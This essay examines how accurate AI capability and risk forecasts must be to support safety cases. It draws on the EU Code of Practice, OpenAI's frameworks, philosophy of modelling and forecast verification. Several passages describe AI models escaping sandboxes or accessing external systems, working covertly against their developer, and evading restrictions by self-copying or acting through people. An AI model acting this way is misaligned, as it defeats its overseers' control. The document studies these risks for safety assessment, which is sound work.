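# How accurate a forecast of AI capabilities and risks must be to support a safety case

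## What a safety case is and where forecasts enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, have begun to write them too, and regulators have begun to ask for much of what goes into them.

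A safety case nearly always has to cover a period of time. Suppose a developer tests a model in January, finds that it gives no useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and argues that the model is therefore safe to offer until the next round of tests in July. The tests show, at best, what the model could do in January. The rest of the argument relies on predictions, for example that nobody will find a way to get much more out of the model before July, or that the updates planned for the spring will add little. How accurate these predictions must be depends on how much room for error the argument leaves. An error of three months does no harm if the developer has left a year to spare, but it ruins the argument if the developer has left six weeks.

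### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where one accident can kill many people. Companies in these industries used to show that something was safe by showing that its design followed the rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without examining the safety of its system as a whole. With a safety case, the company itself has to argue that its system is safe. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument, and a board or a regulator decides. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, the regulator must approve the case before it licenses anyone to build or run the facility. Aerospace firms, armed forces and makers of self-driving cars have since adopted the method.

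The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reviewer presumes the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, returns to the traditional definition from safety engineering, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" based on a body of evidence. Test results do not meet that definition without an explanation of why they are enough.

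Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", often as a maximum level of risk. The argument is the set of claims that, if true, show that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system, with which safeguards in place, and for how long.

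They illustrate this with an invented AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and it breaks down into a list of red lines that the model does not cross. The evidence includes evaluation reports, a consultation with experts on where the red lines belong, and reports by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also includes a forecast, extrapolated from trends, of how much improvements after release will raise the model's abilities. The scope includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps), and for some additional training. Once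 the gains have used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

Forecasts appear throughout this sketch. The objective is a probability of something that has not happened, and at one in ten million a year, no feasible period of observation could confirm it. The buffer is also a forecast, because "a year of expected gains" is an amount of capability, not a date, and somebody has to estimate it. If progress runs at twice the expected speed, the buffer is gone in six months, and a developer that tracks the date rather than the model's capabilities will keep relying on a case that has lapsed.

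Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound. They also report an older complaint about safety cases in general, that a good one is so hard to write and review that the exercise can give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The complaint seems to apply most strongly to forecasts, because a reviewer can repeat a test but can judge a claim about next year only by the method and the forecaster's record.

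### What each kind of argument predicts

A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not cause it even if it could. Each argument requires the developer to predict different things.

An inability argument, the first of these, requires a threat model, which describes how a harm would come about and what abilities it would take. To attack a power grid, for example, an attacker might have to find an unknown flaw in the control software, write code to exploit it, and move through the network unnoticed. The developer works out which steps attackers cannot manage today and sets a capability threshold there, the level of ability at which it will treat a model as able to cause the harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify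 existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards in place during its development.

The inability argument depends on a prediction that the model will stay below the threshold for as long as the case runs, whatever tools and techniques its users find. It also depends on the developer having identified the right abilities in the threat model. If attackers can succeed without the step that the developer thought hardest, a model may be well below the threshold and still be dangerous.

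The argument that a model is incapable of causing serious harm stops working as models improve. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned training run of one type, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. A developer in that position can no longer argue that its model is incapable of cyberattacks, so its safety case needs a different argument for that risk.

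A safety case can argue from safeguards. The developer concedes that the model has a dangerous capability but claims that refusals, filters, monitoring or isolation will stop anyone, including the model itself, from putting it to harmful use. This argument depends on predictions about how much effort people will spend on getting round the filters, which methods they will invent, and whether staff will respond to an alarm in time. Red-teamers sample the attacks known today, so their results don't cover an attack that someone publishes next month.

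When the possible attacker is the model itself, the developer must also predict how well the model could escape. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which it trains and tests models. This is a sensible test of containment for OpenAI's current models but weaker evidence about the next one it trains. After a July 2026 hack involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

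The remaining option is to argue that the model could do the harm, and perhaps get past the safeguards, but would not try. This is a prediction about behaviour in situations the developer has not yet seen. A planned outside assessment of OpenAI's models shows what the evidence might look like. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether models could work covertly against their developer. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that subversion does not appear under strong tests, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

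Of these, the claims about training and internal use concern the past, and the one about tests concerns behaviour under test conditions. Even if Apollo confirms them all, somebody still has to infer that the model will behave the same way next month, with more access and higher stakes, when it may have better reason to think nobody is watching. The claim about detectable reasoning is different because detection would limit the damage if that inference were wrong.

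### Measurements, forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

A number in a safety case may describe today's model, a future level of ability, or a future harm, and these are easy to confuse. For example, a developer's model might complete 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the developer's threshold might be 50%.

The 20% is a measurement, and it can be wrong, for instance because the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, which evaluators call under-elicitation. But this error concerns what the model can do today, so better testing can correct it now.

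If the developer adds that the model will still score under 50% in July, with the best tools its users will have by then, that is a forecast of capability. It goes beyond what the testers observed, but anyone can check it in July.

Now suppose the developer writes that there is less than a 1% chance of someone using the model this year for an attack that costs a billion euros. This is a forecast of harm, and it depends mostly on things outside the model, such as how many people want to mount such an attack, what they can already do without the model, and how quickly their targets repair known flaws. The developer could therefore predict July's score exactly and still be badly wrong about the chance of an attack. A year without such an attack would not show that the forecast was right, because that would also be the most likely outcome if the true chance were 10%.

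Safety cases tend to need all of these, because the tests measure ability but the objective is about harm. The threat model has to link the test results to a conclusion about harm.

### Forecasting duties in the EU Code of Practice

Forecasts of this sort are already part of official practice in the European Union. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models on the market, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The Code's rules on risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, which its drafters expected to apply to between five and fifteen providers. For companies that sign the Code, the Commission has committed to focusing its enforcement on whether they follow it. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date when its AI Office and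 national authorities would start enforcing the Act.

Signatories must define risk tiers for the main dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Each tier corresponds to a measurable capability threshold, and at least one threshold must be higher than any the model has reached. Measure 1.1 then requires a forecast for each risk with tiers. The provider must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

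Providers may also draw on surveys and on forecasts pooled with other providers. Pooling should reduce errors that come from a company knowing only its own models, but it will not help much if all the companies extrapolate the same trend and that trend does not continue.

The Code separates evaluations of the model as it is (Measure 3.2) from estimates of the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4). Providers may express these estimates as numbers or as ratings such as "moderate", but nobody could later score a "moderate" rating as right or wrong.

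Forecasts also affect what a provider may do. Under Measure 4.2, a provider that can reasonably foresee its risks soon becoming unacceptable must take measures before it proceeds, just as if they were already unacceptable. Under Measure 4.1, a provider must also include a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. This margin is the distance between the predicted level of a capability or risk and the level at which the argument fails. It must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, flaws in the assessment itself, and the possibility that people circumvent safeguards. The Code leaves providers to decide how to calculate it.

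Neither measure sets a standard of accuracy. Model evaluations must meet criteria for validity and reproducibility, but a timeline estimate needs only a justification. A provider that gave a range of six years and explained its reasons would seem to comply with the wording. The closest thing to an accuracy requirement is an example in Measure 4.1, which lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that a margin should reflect. On a natural reading, a provider whose past assessments proved too optimistic should keep a wider margin. But the example refers to risk assessments, and it is unclear whether a record of inaccurate timeline estimates would count.

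The Code does have a procedure for correcting mistakes. Before release, the provider must give the AI Office a report that justifies the risks and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The provider must update the report if one of those conditions occurs and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. Providers must also use their best efforts to gather information for their timeline estimates from models already on the market. At its fourth meeting with the Code's signatories, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models in real use could supplement the tests that providers run before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

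### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's models under both the EU Act and a Californian law on frontier AI, and it applies mainly to its released models. OpenAI adopted safety cases for an earlier stage, training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

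A safety case for training relies more on prediction than a case for release does. A release case concerns a model that already exists. A training run is meant to change the model, so a team asking permission to continue is arguing about a system it has not yet been able to test. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment inside and outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release to the public.

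*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes how the September guidelines would work. Someone from another team writes a dissent report on each safety case, looking for gaps and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem is found that may invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI is to start a plan to pause all affected runs.

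These conditions are good for catching a weak forecast, arguably better than the EU's, because the dissenter has to produce a rival estimate. They do not include a figure for how accurate a forecast must be, so the leader holding the veto has to judge whether it is good enough for the decision.

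## When a forecast is adequate for its purpose

Judging whether a forecast is good enough for a decision is similar to a problem that philosophers of science discuss about scientific models, such as climate models. Modellers leave some things out and simplify the rest, so their models are known not to be strictly true. It is more useful to test whether a model is good enough for a particular job than whether it is true.

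### Parker's definitions

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) precisely defines this idea, which she calls adequacy for purpose. She applies it to tools in general, including forecasting systems.

Under one definition, a tool M is adequate for a purpose P in a single instance I exactly when "using M in instance I results in the achievement of purpose P". A tool can meet this definition by luck. Parker imagines a climate scientist who uses a model to work out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if she would often reach the wrong answer using it on similar questions.

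The other definition covers a type of use, C. M is adequate for P if and only if P "is very likely to be achieved" when M is used in a C-type instance. C specifies who uses the tool, by what method and in what range of circumstances. Parker leaves "very likely" open because the probability required can depend on how much is at stake. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the surge at certain places will exceed hazardous levels in the next 48 hours. They follow a set method, with the power on and the climate much as it is today. If the model is adequate for this type of use, they will very probably predict correctly on any given occasion.

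A safety case needs forecasts that are adequate for a type of use, because the reviewer cannot know that a particular forecast will come true. The reviewer can ask whether forecasts made by similar people in a similar way usually come true.

Parker also defines fitness for purpose, which comes in degrees. When a purpose can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent, she ranks the levels of achievement from the minimum acceptable, Pmin, to the most anyone wants, Pmax. The higher the level a tool is adequate for, the fitter it is. For example, a developer might need to know the year in which its models will cross a capability threshold, and ideally want to know the month. A method that reliably gives only the year is adequate for the minimum, but less fit than one that reliably gives the month.

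### What adequacy depends on

According to Parker, a model has to suit its target, its user, the user's method, the circumstances and the purpose together. A model with very accurate equations can fail to explain anything if its users cannot follow the equations. A physical model for teaching can fail because vibrations in the room disturb it. A computer model can fail because one of its simplifications amplifies common errors in the starting data, but it might predict well for a team that estimates those data differently.

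The same thing can happen with AI forecasts. Suppose a developer's formula predicts hacking scores well when the company's own engineers supply results from thorough tests. If an outside group uses the same formula with results from weaker tests, which understate what current models can do, the group's forecasts will be too low.

Adequacy therefore differs from representational accuracy, which is how closely a model matches its target. An evaluator can check accuracy one aspect at a time, but adequacy is harder to check this way because an error in one part of a model may cancel an error in another, or the forecasters may correct a known bias afterwards. Since an adequate model can be built in many ways, the evaluator also needs a hypothesis about how this one works to judge how closely each part should match the observations. Results from one setting may not carry over to another. For example,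 a weather model that is adequate with a full set of starting data may do worse with a reduced set.

A less accurate model can even be the better tool. Parker discusses a 2014 study in which Haasnoot and colleagues built a model to compare water policies for the Rhine delta through the end of the century. They had to explore many options within a five-year programme, so they needed a fast model and could accept coarse results as long as they ranked the policies correctly. The economist Milton Friedman claimed that false assumptions are always harmless in a model that predicts well. The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed this, and the success of the Rhine model would not show that Friedman was right.

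### Consistency, quality and value

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things that people mean by a "good" forecast. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster thinks, quality is the match between the forecast and what happens, and value is the benefit that decision makers get from using it. Parker's adequacy is closest to value when the forecast's purpose is to inform a decision.

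Consistency is the only one of these entirely under the forecaster's control, as Brooks and Doswell (1996) point out, but other people can hardly check it. This matters for safety cases because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to report a lower risk than its staff believe. Leaving out uncertainty is also inconsistent. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy, who calls it an "extreme form of inconsistency" that generally does the most damage to quality and value. If a forecaster believes that a model will probably cross a threshold in autumn but could do so in spring, and writes only "autumn", the reviewer does not learn that it could happen in spring, the possibility that matters most.

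A forecast's value to its users does not depend only on how closely it matches what happens. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of specialists in checking weather forecasts, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The forecast will be right, but almost nobody will benefit from it. In another example, a model predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region, and storms occur there but in different spots. Most standard scores would rate this forecast poorly, yet a forecaster could use it to warn the public.

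Murphy reports that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear. Value may even fall as quality rises if people measure only one aspect of quality, such as bias (the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome) or skill (the improvement over a simple reference method). Value also depends on what the user stands to lose, which is the basis of the cost-loss rule for deciding when a precaution is worth its cost.

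### Three hard examples

In the earlier example, the developer's model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks in January. The safety case requires the score to stay below the developer's threshold of 50% until July.

Suppose the developer has made forty forecasts of this kind before. Each gave a median, which the score was meant to have a 50% chance of exceeding, and an upper limit, which it was meant to have a 5% chance of exceeding. The median was too low 32 times, so it was clearly biased, but the score exceeded the upper limit only twice. For July, the developer gives a median of 28% and an upper limit of 44%. This forecast looks adequate for the safety case, which needs only the upper limit to be dependable and below 50%. But if the developer used the median to decide when the next set of safeguards must be ready, it would tend to start work on them too late.

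The reviewer should still ask why the median is biased. Perhaps the developer keeps underestimating the speed of progress, and its upper limits have held only because they were high enough to cover the error. In that case, the upper limit could also prove too low if progress sped up.

The Joint Working Group accepts that forecasters may deliberately predict a rare event too often when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports. This can make the forecast more useful, but it no longer matches what the forecaster believes. A developer can avoid this problem by reporting its honest forecast and giving the safety margin as a separate number. If the forecaster hides the margin in the forecast, the decision maker may guess its size and subtract it, and nobody will know how much margin is left.

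The timing of a forecast can matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose the developer must decide on 1 March whether to release its model. In February, a forecaster predicts to within four months when the model will cross the threshold. In April, the forecaster uses a better method to predict the date to within two weeks. The April forecast is inadequate for the March decision because it comes too late. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing decisions.

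The April forecast might still help the developer decide whether to withdraw the model, which it can do if the model runs only on its own computers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it cannot recall the copies. Millner and Heyen (2017) analyse a similar problem. In their example, Anna has to position her organisation's resources before a hurricane arrives on Friday. On Sunday she has a rough forecast and knows that better ones are coming, but changing her plans is costly. The value of the forecasting system to her depends on how accurate it is at each stage and how much it costs her to change plans. By the same reasoning, a developer that plans to publish weights needs a good forecast earlier than one that can withdraw its model.

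Forecasts can also be accurate on average but wrong in the range that matters. Suppose that, of a hundred test-score forecasts, ninety concern scores far below the threshold and are each off by two percentage points, while ten concern scores near the threshold and are each too low by twelve. The average error is only three points, but a developer that predicted 44% and considered six points a generous margin would end up at 56%. Errors could well cluster like this, because test scores often rise slowly at first and then quickly through the middle of the range.

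The Joint Working Group warns that pooling forecasts can hide this sort of failure, because the most common conditions dominate the result. In its invented example, a year of rain forecasts is right on 83% of days but misses 23 of the 105 days with rain. In a famous real case, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his tornado forecasts in 1884. Murphy recounted in a later paper that Finley scored over 95% on a measure that also counted correct predictions of no tornado. Tornadoes are so rare that someone who never predicted one would also have scored very well.

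Scoring the forecasts near the threshold separately would remedy this, but only if there are enough of them. For AI there may be none, because a threshold can lie above any level a model has reached. The EU Code requires this of at least one threshold.

### Can anyone know in advance?

A natural objection is that people can find out whether a forecast was adequate only once it is too late. Parker answers a closely related objection, that her view is too demanding because evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate.

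The objection is largely right for a single use. Parker says an evaluator can sometimes wait and see whether the purpose is achieved, but this does not help anyone who has to decide beforehand. Adequacy for a type of use, however, is a hypothesis that people can collect evidence about in advance. They can look at how the model works, since a climate model that leaves out the ocean's internal movements, for example, cannot show how those movements will change. They can also test the model's components, or the whole model on a sample of the uses they care about, such as predicting the output of a set of wind turbines.

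Sometimes a direct test is unacceptable, as when testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor would mean waiting for a breach. Scientists can check the model against the spread of other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, a good result is only weak evidence that the model is right about the reactor. Parker accepts that evaluators will sometimes remain very uncertain, and attributes this to the limits of what people can know, not to a fault in her account.

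Her answer seems right, but it offers little reassurance to someone reviewing a safety case, because most of the evidence about severe harms from AI is indirect. The reviewer has to judge how closely the tests resemble the real situation.

### Model-land

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) describe what goes wrong when modellers avoid that judgement. They use "model-land" for an imaginary world in which people evaluate models against other models and treat the results as probabilities for the real world. The methods all work there because everyone assumes the model is right, and anything the model cannot represent has no chance of happening. Many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, which may have ruled out a banking collapse like that of 2007–08.

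Thompson and Smith distinguish "weather-like" forecasting tasks from "climate-like" ones. In a weather-like task, forecasters use the same forecasting model hundreds of times and soon see the outcomes, so they can learn when to trust it. In a climate-like task, they may make only one forecast, or the outcome may arrive long after the model has gone out of use. Predicting next month's scores on an established AI test is fairly weather-like. Predicting whether a future system will escape its developer's control is climate-like, and a good record of predicting test scores is little evidence that this forecast will be accurate without an argument connecting the two.

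Part of Thompson and Smith's case is mathematical. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow into a huge error in the forecast, which is known as the butterfly effect. Forecasters can deal with it by running a model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith add the "Hawkmoth Effect", which arises when a model's equations are slightly wrong. The forecast probabilities then become badly misleading in time, even with perfect information about the starting point, and more runs of the same model do not help.

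It isn't clear that AI progress is chaotic in this sense, and a straight trend line certainly isn't. But a simpler version of the problem affects trend lines too. A forecaster who calculates a range of uncertainty from a trend normally assumes that the trend will continue, so the range leaves out the chance that it won't.

Experts can separately estimate the chance that the real outcome will fall outside a model's range. Thompson and Smith's example is the 2013 assessment by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change. Climate models gave a central 90% range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. This raised the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%. If a developer's forecast needed the same correction, and errors were equally likely in both directions,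 the chance of exceeding the upper end would be about 17% instead of 5%, which might well be too high for the safety case.

Thompson and Smith recommend expert judgement of this kind as one of two ways out of model-land. The other, for weather-like tasks, is to keep testing a model on new cases. They also reject the common defence that a forecast is the best available. In their work with a network of humanitarian charities, they found that forecasters could predict a heatwave in Pakistan several days ahead, early enough for the charities to act. They expect forecasts of some other hazards to contain almost no useful information, and in those cases would advise the charities to decide on other grounds. Similarly, a developer without an adequate forecast could rely on safeguards that would work even if its model improved much faster than expected, or it could wait.

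### Models of extinction risk

The risk of human extinction from AI is an extreme example of a climate-like problem, since a direct test could kill everyone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a theoretical model would need in order to be informative about this risk. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether anyone could build an AI capable of such extreme optimisation.

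They explain their method with an invented argument about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. To examine this objection, Alice and Bob need a model in which the Moon moves and the flight takes time, but it doesn't have to be an accurate model of space flight. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a model could meet them and still leave out the Moon's diameter, which is needed to tell a hit from a near miss.

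Kovarik and colleagues then take an argument for the extinction hypothesis and derive from each step a condition that an informative model must meet. Its first claim is that people will specify an AI's goals imperfectly, because concepts like happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics. An informative model therefore cannot treat such concepts as basic elements. A model in which the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of defining them.

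The next step in the argument is that an AI with a flawed goal will have reasons to disrupt its environment, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. The model must therefore let the AI change or dismantle almost everything in it. The virtual conference venue Gather Town fails this condition because its objects are inert. According to the argument, enough disruption would then kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and their environment. The model must therefore include outcomes that represent human extinction, which many existing test environments do not.

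The final step is that restrictions on the AI will fail if it is powerful enough, and the paper gives four ways in which this could happen. An informative model must allow at least one of them:

- The AI could act through people or organisations. The model would need other agents, or powerful processes such as economic pressure, that respond flexibly to what the AI does. The characters in the computer game The Sims are too rigid.
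- It could copy itself or build successors, so the model would have to make copying possible.
- It could break the restrictions. For this, the restrictions must be part of the environment, where the AI can attack them, and not unbreakable rules imposed from outside.
- It could do something that nobody foresaw, so the model must contain possibilities unknown to the AI's designer.

Two further conditions apply whatever the argument. First, the modeller must have designed or chosen the model mainly to represent its subject reasonably accurately. The rules of chess meet this condition for someone studying chess, but not for someone studying a medieval war. Second, for each goal of interest, a team of outstanding experts must be able to find a strategy and prove that it is nearly optimal. This is possible for some variants of poker but not for the real world. Researchers could still run experiments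 in a model that failed the second condition, but they could not prove much about it.

The conditions are hard to meet together, because a model with changeable surroundings, flexible agents and breakable restrictions is complicated, and it is hard to prove things about complicated models. None of the environments that Kovarik and colleagues use to illustrate the conditions from the argument allows such proofs. Researchers could run experiments instead, but these might require increasingly powerful AI, which would add to the danger if the danger is real. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not it exists.

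This conclusion is plausible but unproven. The paper has no theorem showing that a model cannot meet all the conditions, and it acknowledges that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. The condition about breakable restrictions is already useful for safety cases. If a developer tests containment in a simulation where the restrictions are fixed rules, the AI cannot break out, so the developer learns nothing about whether a real sandbox would hold. OpenAI's tests avoid this mistake because its models attack real sandboxes.

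### Choosing a convenient purpose

Splitting a hard problem into easier ones is good scientific practice, but it also suggests how a developer could abuse Parker's account. If the quality of a forecast depends on its purpose, a developer whose forecast is inadequate for one purpose could pick another for which it is adequate.

Parker even recommends something that looks similar. When evaluators cannot tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, she advises them to consider a related purpose that is easier to achieve. The philosopher Joel Katzav doubted that her view was useful for climate models, because it is hard to show that they can predict long-term changes within a stated margin of error. He proposed asking whether the models' results are real possibilities. Parker replied that this fits her view, since revealing possibilities is a purpose too.

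She does not discuss developers who do this in bad faith, but her account offers some protection against it. Evaluators must establish the purpose and what would count as achieving it before they can judge the model. The easier purpose must also be of interest, and success at it does not show that the model is adequate for the harder one.

The argument in a safety case largely determines the forecast's purpose, and a forecast may be good enough to defeat the case without being good enough to support it. If the argument requires the model to stay below 50% until July, its supporters must show more than that the model might stay below 50%. A critic only has to show a realistic possibility that the model will exceed 50%, without predicting that it will.

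The developer still chooses the scope of its case. If it cannot forecast twelve months ahead, it may write a case that covers only three, as long as it stops relying on the case when those three months are over.

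## Narrow and total predictive success

A forecast can be right about its target even if its assumptions are false. Economists and philosophers have argued for seventy years about whether this matters, mostly in response to Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". The dispute bears on safety cases because a developer can often predict how its model will score on a test without knowing why the model behaves as it does.

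### Friedman's argument

Many economic theories start from assumptions that are plainly false. A theory of production may assume that business owners care about nothing except profit, and a theory of consumer choice may assume that people can buy any good in infinitely small amounts. Critics objected that nobody should trust a theory built this way. Friedman thought the objection was beside the point, but he never set out his reasoning formally. The philosopher Daniel Hausman drew an argument out of the essay in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). In outline, it runs:

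1. A good hypothesis correctly predicts the phenomena that its author wants it to explain.
2. Therefore, the only test of a hypothesis is whether it correctly predicts those phenomena.
3. Therefore, it is irrelevant whether the assumptions of a hypothesis are realistic.

Friedman held that the ultimate goal of a science is a theory that gives "valid and meaningful" predictions about things nobody has yet observed. This is a form of instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for making predictions.

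It then moves from the aim to a rule about evidence, which Picchio calls the relevance criterion in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*. Under this rule, a fact counts for or against a hypothesis only if it belongs to the class of phenomena the hypothesis is about. This makes the assumptions irrelevant, because they usually concern other phenomena.

In Friedman's best-known example, someone predicts where a tree's leaves will be densest by assuming that each leaf calculates which position will get it the most sunlight. The predictions could be right even though leaves calculate nothing. Friedman did not think the false assumption counted against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis was only about the density of leaves. He made the same point about an expert billiard player, whose shots an observer could predict by assuming that the player rapidly solves equations.

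He went further, writing that the most significant hypotheses have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions, because a hypothesis that explains a lot has to ignore most of the circumstances. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) quotes the passage at length and criticizes economists for still widely accepting it, although other sciences treat assumptions quite differently.

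Friedman wanted what Hausman calls "narrow predictive success", which means being right about the phenomena a hypothesis was designed to predict. Total predictive success means being right about everything the hypothesis implies, including its own assumptions about the world. The leaf hypothesis could have complete narrow success but never total success, because it falsely implies that leaves do mathematics.

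### The used car

Most instrumentalists care about all of a theory's observable consequences. Hausman points out that this view can't support Friedman's conclusion, because people can test the assumptions of economics. If a theory implies that managers make decisions in a certain way, a survey of managers tests one of its predictions, just as a market price does. Richard Lester and other economists had surveyed businesses, and Friedman dismissed their results as irrelevant, which he could do only because he wanted just narrow success.

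Hausman's main objection is that the argument fails even for someone who shares this aim. He compares a theory to a used car. A buyer who only cares whether the car drives safely, economically and comfortably still has good reason to look under the hood, because a corroded brake line is evidence about how the car will drive next winter. Friedman's reasoning would make that evidence irrelevant and a road test the only test of the car.

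Hausman therefore rejects the step from the aim to the test. Even if someone cares only about a result, it does not follow that only past results are evidence about it. He can accept that a good hypothesis predicts its target, and that the assumptions would be irrelevant if the road test were the only evidence. But a road test lasts perhaps an hour, and the buyer will own the car for years. If the buyer could watch all of the car's future journeys before paying, there would be no reason to open the hood.

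The parts therefore matter most when conditions are going to change. Someone who tests a car on a flat road in June, and will only use it in those conditions, can learn nearly everything by driving it for longer. A longer test won't be enough if they plan to take it over a mountain pass in January, so they have to check the brakes, the battery and the cooling system. Picchio reports that Hausman, in a later article, used the word "diagnosis" for this search for the causes that determine whether a model will keep working in new circumstances.

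Picchio's case study is one of Friedman's own successes. In the 1960s, many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. It had narrow success, since changes in either one predicted changes in the other fairly well. Governments hoped to exploit it by increasing the money supply and accepting some inflation in return for lower unemployment.

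Friedman argued in 1968 that this would work only for a while, reasoning from what workers believed. They had agreed to their wages expecting stable prices. When the government put more money into the economy, prices rose before wages did. Labour became cheaper for employers, while workers who were offered slightly higher pay thought they were better off, so employment rose. Once workers noticed that prices had risen, they demanded higher wages, and unemployment returned to its old level with inflation higher than before. The relationship had depended on inflation surprising people, and if a government used it year after year, people would come to expect the inflation.

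In the recession of 1973–75, inflation and unemployment rose together, as Friedman's account had implied they could. Picchio observes that a follower of the 1953 essay could have dismissed the whole critique. The curve was predicting what it was supposed to predict, and the beliefs of workers were not part of its subject. (Some historians dispute the usual story of what economists in the 1960s believed, but the logic of the example doesn't depend on it.)

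A developer is often in the same position as those governments, because it wants to act on its forecasts, and doing so can destroy the relationships that the forecasts depend on.

### In defence of Friedman

On the most sympathetic reading, Friedman never held the view that made him famous. *Milton Friedman's Stance* (Hoover, 2004) argues that he was a causal realist, someone who thinks science should discover the true mechanisms behind what people observe. Hoover's best evidence is a thought experiment Friedman published with the economist Anna Schwartz in 1963. They imagined that the production of dressmakers' pins had risen and fallen well before the rest of the economy for ninety years, and that it was more closely correlated with consumption than a rival measure was. They still would not have accepted a pin theory of the business cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy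 and nobody can think of a way for changes in pin production to move the rest of it.

Hoover reads Friedman as denying only that checking a theory's assumptions is a separate test from checking its implications. Assumptions could still gain or lose support indirectly. Friedman preferred a biological explanation of the leaves to one in which they calculate, because the biological explanation would also predict other things about plants, and success there would make the prediction about leaves more credible. On this reading, Friedman hardly disagrees with Hausman. The reading also seems to fit Friedman's own work on inflation better than the rule that other economists took from the essay.

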